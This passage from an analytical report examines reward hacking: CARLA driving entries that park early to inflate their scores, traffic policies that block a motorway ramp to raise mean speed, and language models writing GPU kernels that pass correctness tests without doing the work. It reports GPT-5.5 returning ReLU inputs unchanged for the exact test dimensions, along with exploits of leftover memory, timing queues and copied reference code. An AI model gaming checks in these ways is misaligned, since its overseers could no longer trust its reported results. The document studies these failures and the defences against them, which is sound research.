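This is probably why the fault attracted little attention earlier. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* uses the same product of completion and penalty, but the routes in that version were only 1 to 2 km long and contained six kinds of traffic situation. By 2023 the best entries scored nearly 80, so they had nothing to gain from parking early. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that stopping early also brings no advantage on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 m long.

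The formula somewhat underestimates how far a car should drive, because it puts the average number of infractions into the exponent. If a car has no collisions on one route and four on another, the average of two gives a penalty of 0.36, but the two actual penalties average 0.56. If all the infractions are collisions with vehicles and occur independently, a car with I = 0.43 should drive about 1.5 km instead of 1.18 km (own arithmetic), but the argument for parking remains the same.

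### Two teams that parked on purpose

Zimmerlin and colleagues' car runs on TransFuser++, a neural network that predicts a path and a target speed from a camera image and a laser scan. The network learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's internal state. This training used no reward, so the driving score didn't influence what the network learned. The team wrote the stop by hand, in code that adds up the distance travelled from the speed sensor, sets the target speed to zero at a chosen distance, and waits for the simulator to end the route.

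The test used the 20 validation routes in Town13, one of CARLA's public maps. The table gives averages over three evaluations for a car trained on all the public towns and for one trained without Town13.

| Training | Parks early | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Without Town13 | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
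| Without Town13 | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The driving scores differ from the products of the two columns before them because CARLA multiplies completion by penalty on each route before averaging, and a car collects many infractions on the routes where it gets far.

Parking multiplied the score by five in one case and by about three and a half in the other, without changing how well the car drives. The gains of 4.1 and 2.7 points are also larger than the noise the team describes, although the team says only that repeated leaderboard submissions of an identical car can differ by more than one point.

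The paper gives two stopping distances, 1.5 km in the main text and 1 km beside the results. Zimmerlin reports a similar test with a stop at 1 km, in which route completion fell from 70.1 to 8.0 percent and the score rose from 0.70 to 4.81. The validation routes average 12.39 km, so 8.0 percent fits a stop at 1 km. A completion of 11.5 percent on the same routes suggests a stop at about 1.4 km, closer to the main text's figure (own arithmetic). The team chose 1.5 km for the official test routes because early results suggested that difficult situations were less dense there. The entry scored 5.2 and came second in the track for cars that rely on sensors alone.

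The winner of that track, *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also parked. It stopped the car after a set distance, but only when the steering wheel was nearly straight, so that the car wouldn't park in the middle of a junction and get hit. Its official score was 3.93 with a stop at 1,300 m, 4.49 at 1,800 m, 6.87 at 2,100 m and 6.35 at 2,400 m. The last two distances are hard to tell apart, because over three submissions each they averaged 5.87 and 5.8, with standard deviations above 0.8. The lower score at 1,300 m more likely reflects a real difference, though it comes from a single submission.

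These results also support the correction for lucky routes. CarLLaVA's infraction rates on the leaderboard imply that I is about 0.48. With that value, the original formula puts the best stopping point at about 1.4 km and the corrected formula puts it at about 1.7 km, which is closer to where the measured scores peaked, beyond 2 km (own arithmetic).

In both cases people found the weakness and programmed the stop. If a team had used the driving score as a reward for reinforcement learning, a policy might have found the same stop by trial and error, but neither entry tests this. Such a policy would not necessarily keep parking at 1.2 km, because the best stopping point moves further along the route as driving improves. A car that improved from I = 0.43 to I = 0.6 would score highest by driving almost 2 km, and a car with I above 0.907 would score highest by finishing. But a policy that always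 parks early gets no practice on the later parts of the route.

### Whether the other entries parked too

Zimmerlin and colleagues go further and infer that every good entry to Leaderboard 2.0 stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than about 18 percent of the routes. But a car can also fail to finish because it gets stuck, leaves the route or runs into a software error. In their own tests, an older driving network called UniAD completed 1.4 percent of the validation routes even though it had no parking rule.

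Zimmerlin lists how often each entry was "blocked" (took no action for 180 seconds) per kilometre. A route can end this way only once, so multiplying the rate by the average distance driven gives the approximate share of routes that ended with a motionless car. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Entry | Route completion | Blocked per km | Routes ending blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | 18.1% | 0.453 | 84% |
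| TransFuser++ | 11.3% | 0.727 | 85% |
| LRM | 9.6% | 0.598 | 59% |
| Kyber-E2E | 8.5% | 0.000 | 0% |

The first two entries parked deliberately, and about 85 percent of their routes ended blocked. Kyber-E2E, which scored 3.5, has no blocked routes, so it can't have used a rule that parks the car and waits, or got stuck for three minutes. Its routes must have ended for other reasons, such as the car straying more than 30 m from the route or the program failing. A team could deliberately end a route in one of these ways, but the figures contain no evidence of this.

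LRM, the best entry before 2024 with a score of 1.2, is harder to judge. More than half of its routes ended with the car blocked, and the record looks the same whether a car parks or gets stuck. Getting stuck is common enough to explain the blocked routes. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that many blocked cars have just had a collision.

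The word "implicitly" would cover these cases if it means only that a car stopped before the end. But then the claim is true of every car that failed to finish, and it doesn't show whether a team exploited the score. The evidence supports the claim that two leading teams parked on purpose. Cars that got stuck by accident may also have scored higher than they would have by driving on.

### Counting infractions per kilometre

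To remove the incentive, Zimmerlin and colleagues propose replacing the infraction penalty with the infraction coefficient I. The exponent on each penalty factor is then the number of infractions divided by the kilometres driven:

normalised score = route completion × I

If infractions occur at a steady rate, I stays constant along the route and the score is about 100xI. The score then rises linearly with progress, so the car always scores highest by finishing the route.

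The repair divides by distance travelled, which the car controls. The same kind of denominator caused trouble for the cart and the walking robot. A car that never moves has an undefined rate, zero infractions over zero kilometres. With a guard constant, the rate becomes 0 and I becomes 1, the best possible value. Even without a guard constant, a car that rolls forward one metre and parks has an infraction rate of 0. Multiplying by route completion keeps both cars' scores low, because the first has completed none of the route and the second almost none.

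The normalised score is also more lenient. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and finishes a 10 km route scores 60, compared with 0.6 under the original formula. Zimmerlin suggests lowering all the penalty factors if organisers want to avoid this. Multiplying each factor by 0.2, which lowers the factor for hitting a vehicle from 0.6 to 0.12, kept scores in a similar range to the original ones. With these factors, stopping at 1 km reduced the normalised score from 5.02 to 0.98, whereas it had raised the original score almost sevenfold.

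### What CARLA changed in version 2.1

The organisers chose a different formula. CARLA announced Leaderboard 2.1 for March 2025 and explained that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is still route completion times a penalty, but the penalty is now

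P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. One collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 1/1.7, or 0.59, almost the same as under version 2.0. Ten such collisions multiply it by 1/8, whereas under that version they multiplied it by 0.006.

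CARLA describes this as a change from an exponential penalty to a linear one, and says early stopping no longer works. That is correct if the infraction rate is steady. If the coefficients add up to c per kilometre, the score is 100x/(1 + cLx), which always rises with x. But the rise is slight for a poor driver. A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre, which corresponds to I = 0.43, would score 4.9 if it parked after 1.18 km of a 10.3 km route, 7.2 if it parked halfway and 7.7 if it finished (own arithmetic).

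When the infraction rate isn't steady, stopping can still raise the score. The table compares the three formulas on a 10 km route where the only infractions are collisions with vehicles. The normalised score uses the original penalty factors, and the calculations are my own.

| Car | Version 2.0 | Normalised | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks at 1 km after 1 collision | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Finishes with 10 collisions | 0.6 | 60 | 12.5 |
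| Parks at 5 km with no collisions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes with 2 collisions, both after 5 km | 36 | 90 | 41.7 |

The first two cars have the same collision rate, and the one that finishes scores higher under both new formulas. The other two drive equally well for 5 km, after which the route gets harder. Under version 2.1, the car that parks before the harder stretch still scores higher. A car that can recognise a difficult junction or motorway merge ahead could exploit this by parking before it, though that would take better judgement than stopping after a fixed distance.

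The normalised score handles this case much better, because two collisions in 10 km is still a low rate. It can also favour parking, but only if the second half is far worse than the first. After a clean first half, a car would need about 14 collisions in the second half before parking scored higher. *SimLingo* (Renz et al.) refers readers to a proposal for a better way to calculate the score, but reports its own leaderboard results with the official formula.

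### Slow driving and Bench2Drive's efficiency metric

A car can also avoid infractions by driving slowly. Renz and colleagues write in *SimLingo* that Leaderboard 1.0 had no penalty for low speed, and that most programs drove very slowly because this made it easier to react to other traffic. The earlier version of TransFuser++ chose among target speeds of at most 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. For Leaderboard 2.0, which includes motorways and the minimum-speed penalty, Zimmerlin and colleagues raised the maximum target speed to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

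The penalty made cars drive faster, but it did not reward driving faster than needed to avoid it. On an open road, PDM-Lite drives at 72 percent of the speed limit, which Zimmerlin says was enough in practice to avoid the penalty.

Bench2Drive leaves the minimum-speed penalty out of its driving score and reports speed separately as an efficiency metric, the ratio of the car's speed to the speed of the vehicles around it. A car that completes every route very slowly but without an infraction can therefore get a perfect driving score, and its slowness shows up only in the efficiency metric.

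The denominator of this ratio depends on the speed of other vehicles, so a car that stands still while traffic flows past has an efficiency of 0. But when a slow car holds up the traffic behind it, for example on a single-lane road, the ratio can stay close to 1 because every vehicle is slow.

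## Mean speed of traffic: a car that never merges

When a reward averages speed over many vehicles, a few stopped cars barely lower it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied a traffic simulation in which the reward was the mean speed of all cars. A self-driving car controlled by a large enough neural network learned to stop on the motorway ramp, blocking the cars behind it.

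### What the car learned

In the recorded talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) describes an experiment in which simulated human drivers control most of the cars on a motorway and its ramp, and a trained policy controls a self-driving car among them. The policy's reward depends on the traffic as a whole, because one well-driven car can smooth out stop-and-go waves for the cars around it.

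A small network learned roughly what the designers wanted, timing the car's merge so that other drivers didn't have to slow down, and a somewhat larger network did this more smoothly. Beyond a certain network size, the behaviour changed abruptly and the car blocked the ramp. No other car could then join the motorway, so the traffic already on it moved fast, and the one stationary car hardly affected the average. According to Steinhardt, blocking the ramp maximises mean speed.

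*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the damage in the same traffic problem, with a small number of self-driving cars. The true reward was minus the total commute time of all vehicles. A policy that imitates human drivers scored −2,280, and one trained directly on the true reward scored −930. Policies trained on mean speed blocked the ramp and scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the human-like policy. The scores for policies trained on either reward are medians over five runs.

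### Why blocking the ramp raises the average

If 22 cars all merge and drive at 22 m/s, their mean speed is 22 m/s. If two wait on the ramp and never arrive while the other 20 drive at 30 m/s, the mean is 600/22, or 27.3 m/s (own arithmetic, as in the 22-car examples below).

The two stopped cars lower the sum of speeds by 44 m/s, and the other 20 raise it by 160 m/s. Blocking raises the mean speed as soon as those 20 drive faster than 24.2 m/s, which is only 10 percent faster than before. If a single car waits, a gain of less than 5 percent by the others is enough. The threshold is lower on a busier road, because each stopped car is a smaller share of the total.

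A car can't go slower than zero, so each waiting car lowers the average by at most 1 m/s compared with the case where all 22 merge. The reduction is the same 1 m/s whether the driver has waited ten seconds or an hour, but the driver's travel time keeps growing for as long as the car stands there. If the average covered only cars in motion, the two waiting cars wouldn't lower it, and it would be 30 m/s.

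The same reward can be harmless on another road. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) trained one robot car among 21 human-driven ones on a single-lane ring. The reward was the mean speed of all 22 cars minus a penalty for the robot's acceleration. If the robot parks on the ring, the other cars soon stop behind it and the mean speed falls to zero. The robot learned to prevent stop-and-go waves. A car parked on a motorway ramp delays only the cars behind it and speeds up the rest, so a policy can exploit mean speed there.

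### Larger networks and later findings on capability

Pan and colleagues varied network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable policies often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Steinhardt describes the usual pattern as one in which the proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation increases, while the intended reward rises for a while and then falls.

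In the traffic case, blocking the ramp scored higher than merging, whatever the size of the network. The small networks merged only because they had not learned the higher-scoring policy, so a test on a small network would not have revealed the problem to the designer.

It is less clear whether more capable systems exploit rewards more often in general. Later studies mostly examine language models that write code or use software tools, and their results are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports visible reward hacking only above a size threshold, much like the one in the traffic experiment, but this finding comes from one environment. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that more capable models hacked less often among Anthropic's reasoning models.

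*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones fell behind on the hidden tests. Part of their larger gap may therefore come from brittle code rather than exploits.

The models in these comparisons also differ in ways other than size, so the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer a general effect of scale. It cites a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks in 0.6 percent of cases and a sibling with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that the kind of training matters as well as model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also compares siblings to study the effect of reinforcement learning.

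The traffic result is compatible with all of this. Pan and colleagues kept the task and the reward fixed and strengthened the optimiser, so their experiment shows that a stronger optimiser can find a flaw that a weaker one misses. It doesn't predict how often a newer language model will exploit a different task.

### Averaging over completed trips

Steinhardt suggests that mean commute time might have been a better reward, since no car could then stand still without penalty. That depends on whether the average includes unfinished trips. The easiest way to compute mean travel time is to record each car's time when it arrives, which leaves out any car that never does.

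Suppose the 22 cars start at once and each has to cover 1,320 m, which takes 60 s at 22 m/s and 44 s at 30 m/s.

| Measure | All 22 cars merge | Two cars never merge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed on the way | 22 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
| Mean time, completed trips only | 60 s | 44 s |
| Mean time, all cars, after 5 minutes | 60 s | 67 s |
| Mean time, all cars, after 1 hour | 60 s | 367 s |

Like mean speed, the average over completed trips favours blocking the ramp. It is worse in one respect, because it leaves out the two waiting cars entirely, while mean speed counts them as zeros. Accuracy over attempted questions leaves out skipped questions in the same way.

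The same fault can occur outside traffic. If a program that schedules computing jobs is rewarded for keeping the mean waiting time of finished jobs low, it can improve its score by never starting the long ones.

### Charging for every car at every step

Designers can include unfinished trips by subtracting one unit from the reward at every time step for each car that has not yet arrived. With one-second steps, a car that takes 60 s to arrive reduces the total reward by 60, and a car still waiting after an hour has reduced it by 3,600. Over an episode, the penalties add up to the total time that all the cars have spent on their trips so far. The reward no longer has a denominator, and it can be computed without knowing when or whether any car will arrive.

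This way of counting is the basis of Little's law, a result from the theory of queues:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of cars present, λ is the average number that arrive per second, and W is the average time each one spends in the system. If one car arrives every two seconds and each takes 60 s, there are 30 cars on the road on average. When the arrival rate is fixed, a policy that reduces the average number of cars present also reduces their average travel time. The law describes long-run averages when cars leave as fast as they arrive, which they no longer do once a ramp is blocked. The sum of the charges remains correct even then, because it counts the seconds each car has spent in the system.

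In the example, the total penalty is 22 × 60 = 1,320 if every car merges. If two cars never merge, it is 20 × 44 = 880, plus 2 for every second of the episode. The two totals are equal at 220 s. In a shorter episode, blocking the ramp still gives the lower penalty, so the designer has to let episodes run long enough for the two cars' waiting to outweigh the time that the other cars save.

Discounting can have the same effect as a short episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a penalty incurred after five minutes counts for only about 5 percent of its value. Even if the episode never ended, the discounted penalties would total 996 when everyone merges and 915 when two cars wait forever, so waiting would still score better. With a factor of 0.999, the totals are 1,282 and 2,861, so merging scores better. The two totals are equal at a factor of about 0.994.

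The count also has to include cars that can't get onto the simulated road, starting from the moment they were due to appear. If a simulator adds a new car to the ramp only when there is room, a blocked ramp keeps later arrivals out of the simulation, and they go uncounted. The policy would then be reducing the arrival rate λ, which Little's law treats as given.

### A penalty for standing vehicles

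Villarreal and colleagues use a partial version of this repair at a simulated road junction. The robot cars drive on the busy north–south road, and human drivers on the quieter east–west road have to wait for a safe gap. The reward at each step is

R = −t × Σ((V_max − v)/V_max) / (n + ε) − 0.2 × s

V_max is the speed limit, v is the speed of each car, n is the number of cars, ε is a guard constant and s is the number of cars standing still. The fraction is the average shortfall from the speed limit, so it has the same weakness as mean speed. The last term is a count, so two standing cars incur a penalty of 0.4 per step whether there are 22 cars on the road or 220.

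Whether a penalty of 0.4 is enough depends on t. With a speed limit of 30 m/s, the average shortfall in the 22-car example is 0.27 if everyone merges and 0.09 if two cars wait. If t is 1, merging scores −0.27 and waiting scores −0.49, so merging is better. But Villarreal and colleagues define t as the current time step, which rises to 400 over an episode. On that definition, waiting scores better from the third step onwards, because the difference in average shortfall outweighs the penalty.

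Their robots did not exploit this. With human drivers alone, the mean speed was 3.50 m/s and the east–west queue was five vehicles long. Robots that took camera-like images as input raised the mean speed to 4.75 m/s and shortened the queue to three vehicles. With exact positions and speeds as input, the mean speed reached 5.90 m/s and the queue was again three vehicles long. The junction differs from the ramp, so these results don't show that the same weights would prevent a blocked ramp.

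A penalty for stopped cars may also miss a car that creeps forward at walking pace. A penalty for every car that has not arrived applies to that car too.

For their own motorway merge, Villarreal and colleagues use a reward that compares every car's speed with a desired speed. They square the deviations, add them up and take the square root, so one large deviation counts for more than several small ones. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, this part of the reward would be 0.73 in the example if all the cars merge and 0.70 if two wait. But if only one car waits and the other 21 drive at 30 m/s, it rises to 0.79, and blocking again scores higher than merging. Squaring increases the penalty for a stopped car, but the penalty still has a limit. Villarreal and colleagues also placed robot cars only on the motorway, where they couldn't park on the ramp.

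### Paying for the merge and staying close to human driving

A designer can also reward the merge itself. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), a car earns 5 to 20 points for finishing, depending on a driver-type setting. It loses 5 or 10 points for a collision and 5 for forcing another car to brake hard. A car that stays on the ramp never gets the finishing reward. At the lowest setting, however, forcing one hard brake cancels that reward, so a car that can merge only by forcing one gains nothing by merging (own arithmetic).

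Cars can get stuck on a ramp even when the reward discourages it. In *Act to Reason* (2021), a car in training sometimes stopped to wait for traffic and then stayed put after the traffic had moved on. The average reward dropped suddenly when this happened, and recovered after random exploration eventually got the car moving again. Under a mean-speed reward, more exploration could instead lead a car that merges well to discover that it can block the ramp.

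Laidlaw and colleagues keep mean speed as the reward and add a penalty for behaviour that is rare among human drivers. Mean speed goes together with short commutes when people drive normally, and people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The method compares how much time the trained policy and a human-like policy spend in each situation. It maximises

J − λ√χ²

where J is the normalised return from mean speed, λ here is the strength of the penalty, and χ² measures how far the two distributions of time differ. Suppose a human-like car spends 1 percent of its time standing on the ramp. For a policy that spends 2 percent there, √χ² is about 0.1, and for one that spends 90 percent there it is about 8.9 (own arithmetic). The penalty thus leaves room for small improvements and makes a permanent block very expensive.

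The best version scored −1,150 on total commute time, about half the size of the human-like policy's negative score and not far from the −930 of direct training. A simpler version that compares only the actions chosen in each situation did almost as well here, scoring −1,290. These figures come from the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one requires measuring the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a suggested strength from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under human-like driving, but a designer still needs to estimate that correlation.

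## Speed-up over a reference program: code that computes nothing

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks consist largely of such steps, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. Few programmers can write fast kernels, and several research groups now train language models to write them. These groups usually reward speed-up, which is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the model's program.

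As with the cart's energy ratio, doing nothing would score far higher than doing the task well. The reward therefore includes a gate, a condition that a program must meet before it earns anything. Here the gate is a correctness test, which requires the program's output to match the reference program's on a set of test inputs.

### How the rewards work

KernelBench, the benchmark behind much of this work, contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task gives the model a reference program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The model writes a replacement, and a checker runs both programs on the same random inputs, tests whether their outputs match within a small tolerance and times both programs.

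In the formulas below, s is the speed-up, and C is 1 if the program passes the correctness test and 0 if it fails. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model with the score

S = C × (0.3 + s)

A correct program that is twice as fast as the reference earns 2.3, of which 0.3 is a bonus for correctness. An incorrect program earns 0. With a bonus of 1 instead, the model concentrated on correct programs and explored speed improvements less. Without any bonus, the reward stopped rising during training.

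Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, capped the speed-up at 3, so that a timing error could not produce a huge reward:

R = C × (1 + min(s, 3))

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a logistic function, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

R = C / (1 + e^(1.8 − 1 − s))

### A ratio without an upper limit

Suppose the reference program takes 4 ms. A replacement that takes 2 ms has a speed-up of 2, and one that returns after 0.01 ms has a speed-up of 400. The ratio grows without limit as the running time approaches zero, and it doesn't depend on whether the replacement skipped necessary work.

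Leaving out work is often good programming. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 64-fold speed-up on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The reference performs a full matrix multiplication, zeros included, whereas the model's program multiplies each row of the second matrix by a single number. It does far less work and gets the same result for every input. Only the correctness test distinguishes this program from one that skips necessary work.

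A weak test therefore does harm, and how much depends on the reward formula. The table compares a correct program with a speed-up of 1.1 to a program that computes nothing and has a speed-up of 400 whenever it passes. The last column shows how often the second program must pass to earn the same average reward as the first (own arithmetic).

| Reward | Correct program | Empty program that passes | Break-even pass rate |
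|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 1.4 | 400.3 | 0.35% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.0 | 53% |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.57 | 1.0 | 57% |

A bounded reward makes it much less attractive to gamble on a faulty test, but it doesn't make an empty program score lower than a real one. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, an empty program that passes earns as much as a working program that runs three times as fast as the reference, and it is much easier to write.

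### The ReLU program that returned its input

ReLU, a simple neural-network operation, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a table of 1.6 billion random numbers between 0 and 1. None of them is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exploited this. Its program returns the table unchanged if the table has exactly the dimensions used in the test, and otherwise runs a real ReLU kernel. The program passed the standard test with a 374-fold speed-up, the highest in the benchmark.

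No real ReLU program could come close to that figure unless the reference were extremely slow. A real program has to read 6.4 GB and write another 6.4 GB, which takes at least 2.7 ms on the graphics processor that Zhang and colleagues used (own arithmetic). The reference has to move the same data, so a replacement can save at most the time the reference takes beyond that minimum.

Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking, because the dimensions match the test exactly and the program includes a working kernel for other cases. The code is certainly tailored to the test, but the prompt shows the model how the checker generates its inputs, and specialising a kernel to known dimensions is normal practice. The model may have extended that practice to the input values, where it is not valid. Either way, the program gives wrong answers for a table of the same size that contains negative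 numbers.

Training on speed-up would reinforce this behaviour if it used the same test. But GPT-5.5 wrote this program during an evaluation, so the case doesn't show that such training produced the behaviour.

### The corrected scores

The program computes tables of other sizes correctly, so testing it on those would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions and changed the values. They ran each program on the original inputs, the inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the inputs with their signs reversed. They counted a program as incorrect if it failed any of these runs. The ReLU program failed the run with reversed signs, which also exposed the most failures overall.

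They also made the reference faster by turning on a setting that lets PyTorch use the processor's specialised matrix units. Without it, a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by using those units. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than the reference on average. It was still the best of the seven models tested.

Programs that cheated account for less than half of that fall. On chains of operations, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then lowered it to 0.85. The new inputs had more effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the change of reference. Some of the programs that failed on the new inputs had ordinary numerical errors rather than shortcuts.

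These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values. Replacing a speed-up of 1 with 374 on one of 100 tasks raises a geometric mean by about 6 percent but adds about 3.7 to an arithmetic mean (own arithmetic). An uncapped training reward computed separately for each program lacks this protection.

The averages also leave out every task that a model failed. When Zhang and colleagues made the numerical tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's share of correct single operations fell from 99 to 83 percent, but its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter test removed many of its slower programs from the average.

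### Tasks whose correct answer is always zero

On three KernelBench tasks, a program that computes nothing is correct. One of these tasks takes the maximum of each row, then subtracts the mean of that single number. The result is always zero, and the last step leaves zero unchanged.

GPT-5.5 recognised this in all three tasks and returned zeros, with speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235. Dividing the reference times by these figures gives running times of about 22, 11 and 18 microseconds (own arithmetic). Returning zeros takes roughly the same time in each task, so the speed-ups differ mostly because the reference times differ. This minimum running time has the same effect as the guard constant in the cart's ratio.

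These programs give the right output for every input, so no choice of test inputs can expose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the three tasks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also removed them, along with eight others in which algebra eliminates most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues kept tasks like those eight, because the output still depends on the input and the program has to compute something. The choice to keep or remove such tasks depends on whether the benchmark should measure algebraic insight or skill at writing kernels.

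### Leftover answers and untimed work

A correctness test can also pass code that computes nothing because of how the checker handles memory. A graphics processor doesn't necessarily clear memory when a program finishes with it. If the checker runs the reference first and releases its output, the next program may receive the same block of memory with the correct answer still in it.

Baronio and colleagues found that a program that computed only part of its output could pass in this way. A program that wrote nothing would presumably pass too. They solved the problem by running the model's program before the reference. Tam and colleagues keep the reference output in memory until the comparison is done, so no other program can receive that block of memory.

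Li and colleagues found a fault in the timing instead. Their model's programs moved work into additional processing queues, which distorted the time measurement and produced a false 18-fold speed-up. A better correctness test would not catch this, because the programs do the work. Tam and colleagues reject programs that move timed work into a queue that isn't synchronised with the main one.

### Copying the reference

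A model can also pass the correctness test by copying the reference or calling it. The resulting program still does the full computation, so its speed-up is about 1.0. It earns a reward of 1.3 under the formula of Baronio and colleagues and 2.0 under that of Liu and colleagues, far less than an empty program could earn but more than most early attempts at writing a kernel.

Baronio and colleagues started with QwQ-32B, which produced a correct program in only 11 percent of attempts when it had eight turns to improve one. Its average speed-up was 0.08, counting failures as zero. The smaller models they had tried first often wrote code that copied the reference, fell back on it after an error, or inherited its methods.

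The learning algorithm amplifies this. It compares 16 programs for the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 15 programs fail and one passes, the passing program is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, whether it earned 1.3 or 400.3 (own calculation). A copy of the reference program is then reinforced as strongly as a much faster kernel would be.

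Baronio and colleagues switched to the stronger QwQ-32B partly because a model that can write correct kernels relies less on copying. Copying is easy and occurs mainly in models that can't do the task. In the traffic experiment, by contrast, only larger networks learned to block the ramp.

Tehrani and colleagues describe two tricks called the identity kernel and the no-op kernel. Despite the names, PyTorch still does the real computation in their examples. The identity kernel copies PyTorch's finished output, and the no-op kernel adds zeros or multiplies by ones. Both add a little work to make the program appear to contain a custom kernel. Tehrani and colleagues also list direct calls to the reference, kernels whose output the program ignores, kernels in a branch that never runs, and kernels that the program never calls.

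Liu and colleagues describe a milder form, which they call lazy optimisation. The model writes a kernel for a trivial step and leaves the slow steps to PyTorch. Their formula makes this a sensible choice, because matching the reference earns 2.0 and beating it by 20 percent earns only 2.2. A model that can reliably match the reference should attempt the faster version only if its chance of success is above 91 percent (own arithmetic). AutoTriton, an earlier model, matched or beat the reference on 30.6 percent of the chained tasks but reached a speed-up of 1.2 on only 9.2 percent.

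### Repairing the test and banning tricks

Some countermeasures, such as changing the input values and protecting the reference output, make the test better at rejecting wrong answers, however the program produced them. Others reject particular kinds of code even when the answer is right. Preventing a program from copying the reference program requires the second kind, because a copy's output is correct on every input.

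More test inputs help only if they vary in a way that exposes the error. Li and colleagues check each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. This should catch rare errors, but the ReLU program still passes if all 1,000 inputs contain only positive numbers.

Baronio and colleagues give a score of zero to any program whose text contains PyTorch's neural-network functions or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". These rules take little compute, but because they depend on wording, they can reject a harmless use of a keyword and miss a copy written differently. They do not report the rules' effect separately. With the full training method, their model's share of tasks solved correctly rose from 56 to 82 percent and its average speed-up from 0.53 to 1.10, taking the best of 16 attempts.

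The results for AutoTriton show how such a rule can fail. Its training gave no reward to code without the marker that declares a kernel in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Liu and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the released model's programs for single operations still contained cheats, such as declaring a kernel and never calling it. Their checker records which kernels run and rejects any program that runs none.

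Tehrani and colleagues first analyse the code to see whether the main program can reach a custom kernel, then ask GPT-5 to judge whether the kernel does meaningful work. They don't report how much either check reduced cheating. After training, the share of correct programs rose from 43.7 to 77.0 percent, while average speed-up rose only from 0.73 to 0.81.

The table shows what each check is likely to catch and miss, judging by how it works.

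| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled and sign-reversed inputs | Shortcuts that need ordinary test values | Shortcuts that work on all four versions |
| Protected reference output | Answers left in memory | Answers guessed from the inputs |
| Banned words | Obvious copies | Copies in other words |
| Code analysis for a reachable kernel | Kernels that nothing refers to | Decoys, and kernels in a branch that never runs |
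| Record of kernels that ran | Kernels that never run | Decoys that do run |
| Language model as judge | Decoys and new tricks, if it recognises them | Whatever it misjudges |

Zhang and colleagues also tried hiding the test inputs and dimensions from the models. When the models rewrote the programs that had still cheated after the corrections, none of the known shortcuts worked. Hiding the dimensions also rules out some legitimate optimisations, because fast kernels often rely on known dimensions. One legitimate GPT-5.5 program was 2.2 times as fast as the reference partly because it was written for exactly 64 channels.

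Two language models read the code of 453 programs that passed the new tests and still beat the reference, to find the remaining cheats. Both models flagged six programs, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed four as reward hacks. One of the four used the wrong targets in an average over about a billion random entries, but the average barely changed, so the error stayed within the tolerance.

Another of the four programs is harder to call a hack. It computes the running product of each row of numbers and stops when the product reaches exactly zero, leaving zeros in the rest of the output. This gives the right answer for all finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. One judge objected that it would fail on inputs of 1 or more, but the program stops only once the product is zero. The 4.3-fold speed-up is less reliable, because the product of the test inputs reaches zero after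 about 150 of the 32,768 numbers in each row. On inputs whose product never reaches zero, the program would have to do all the multiplications.

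## Accuracy over attempted questions: a model that declines to answer

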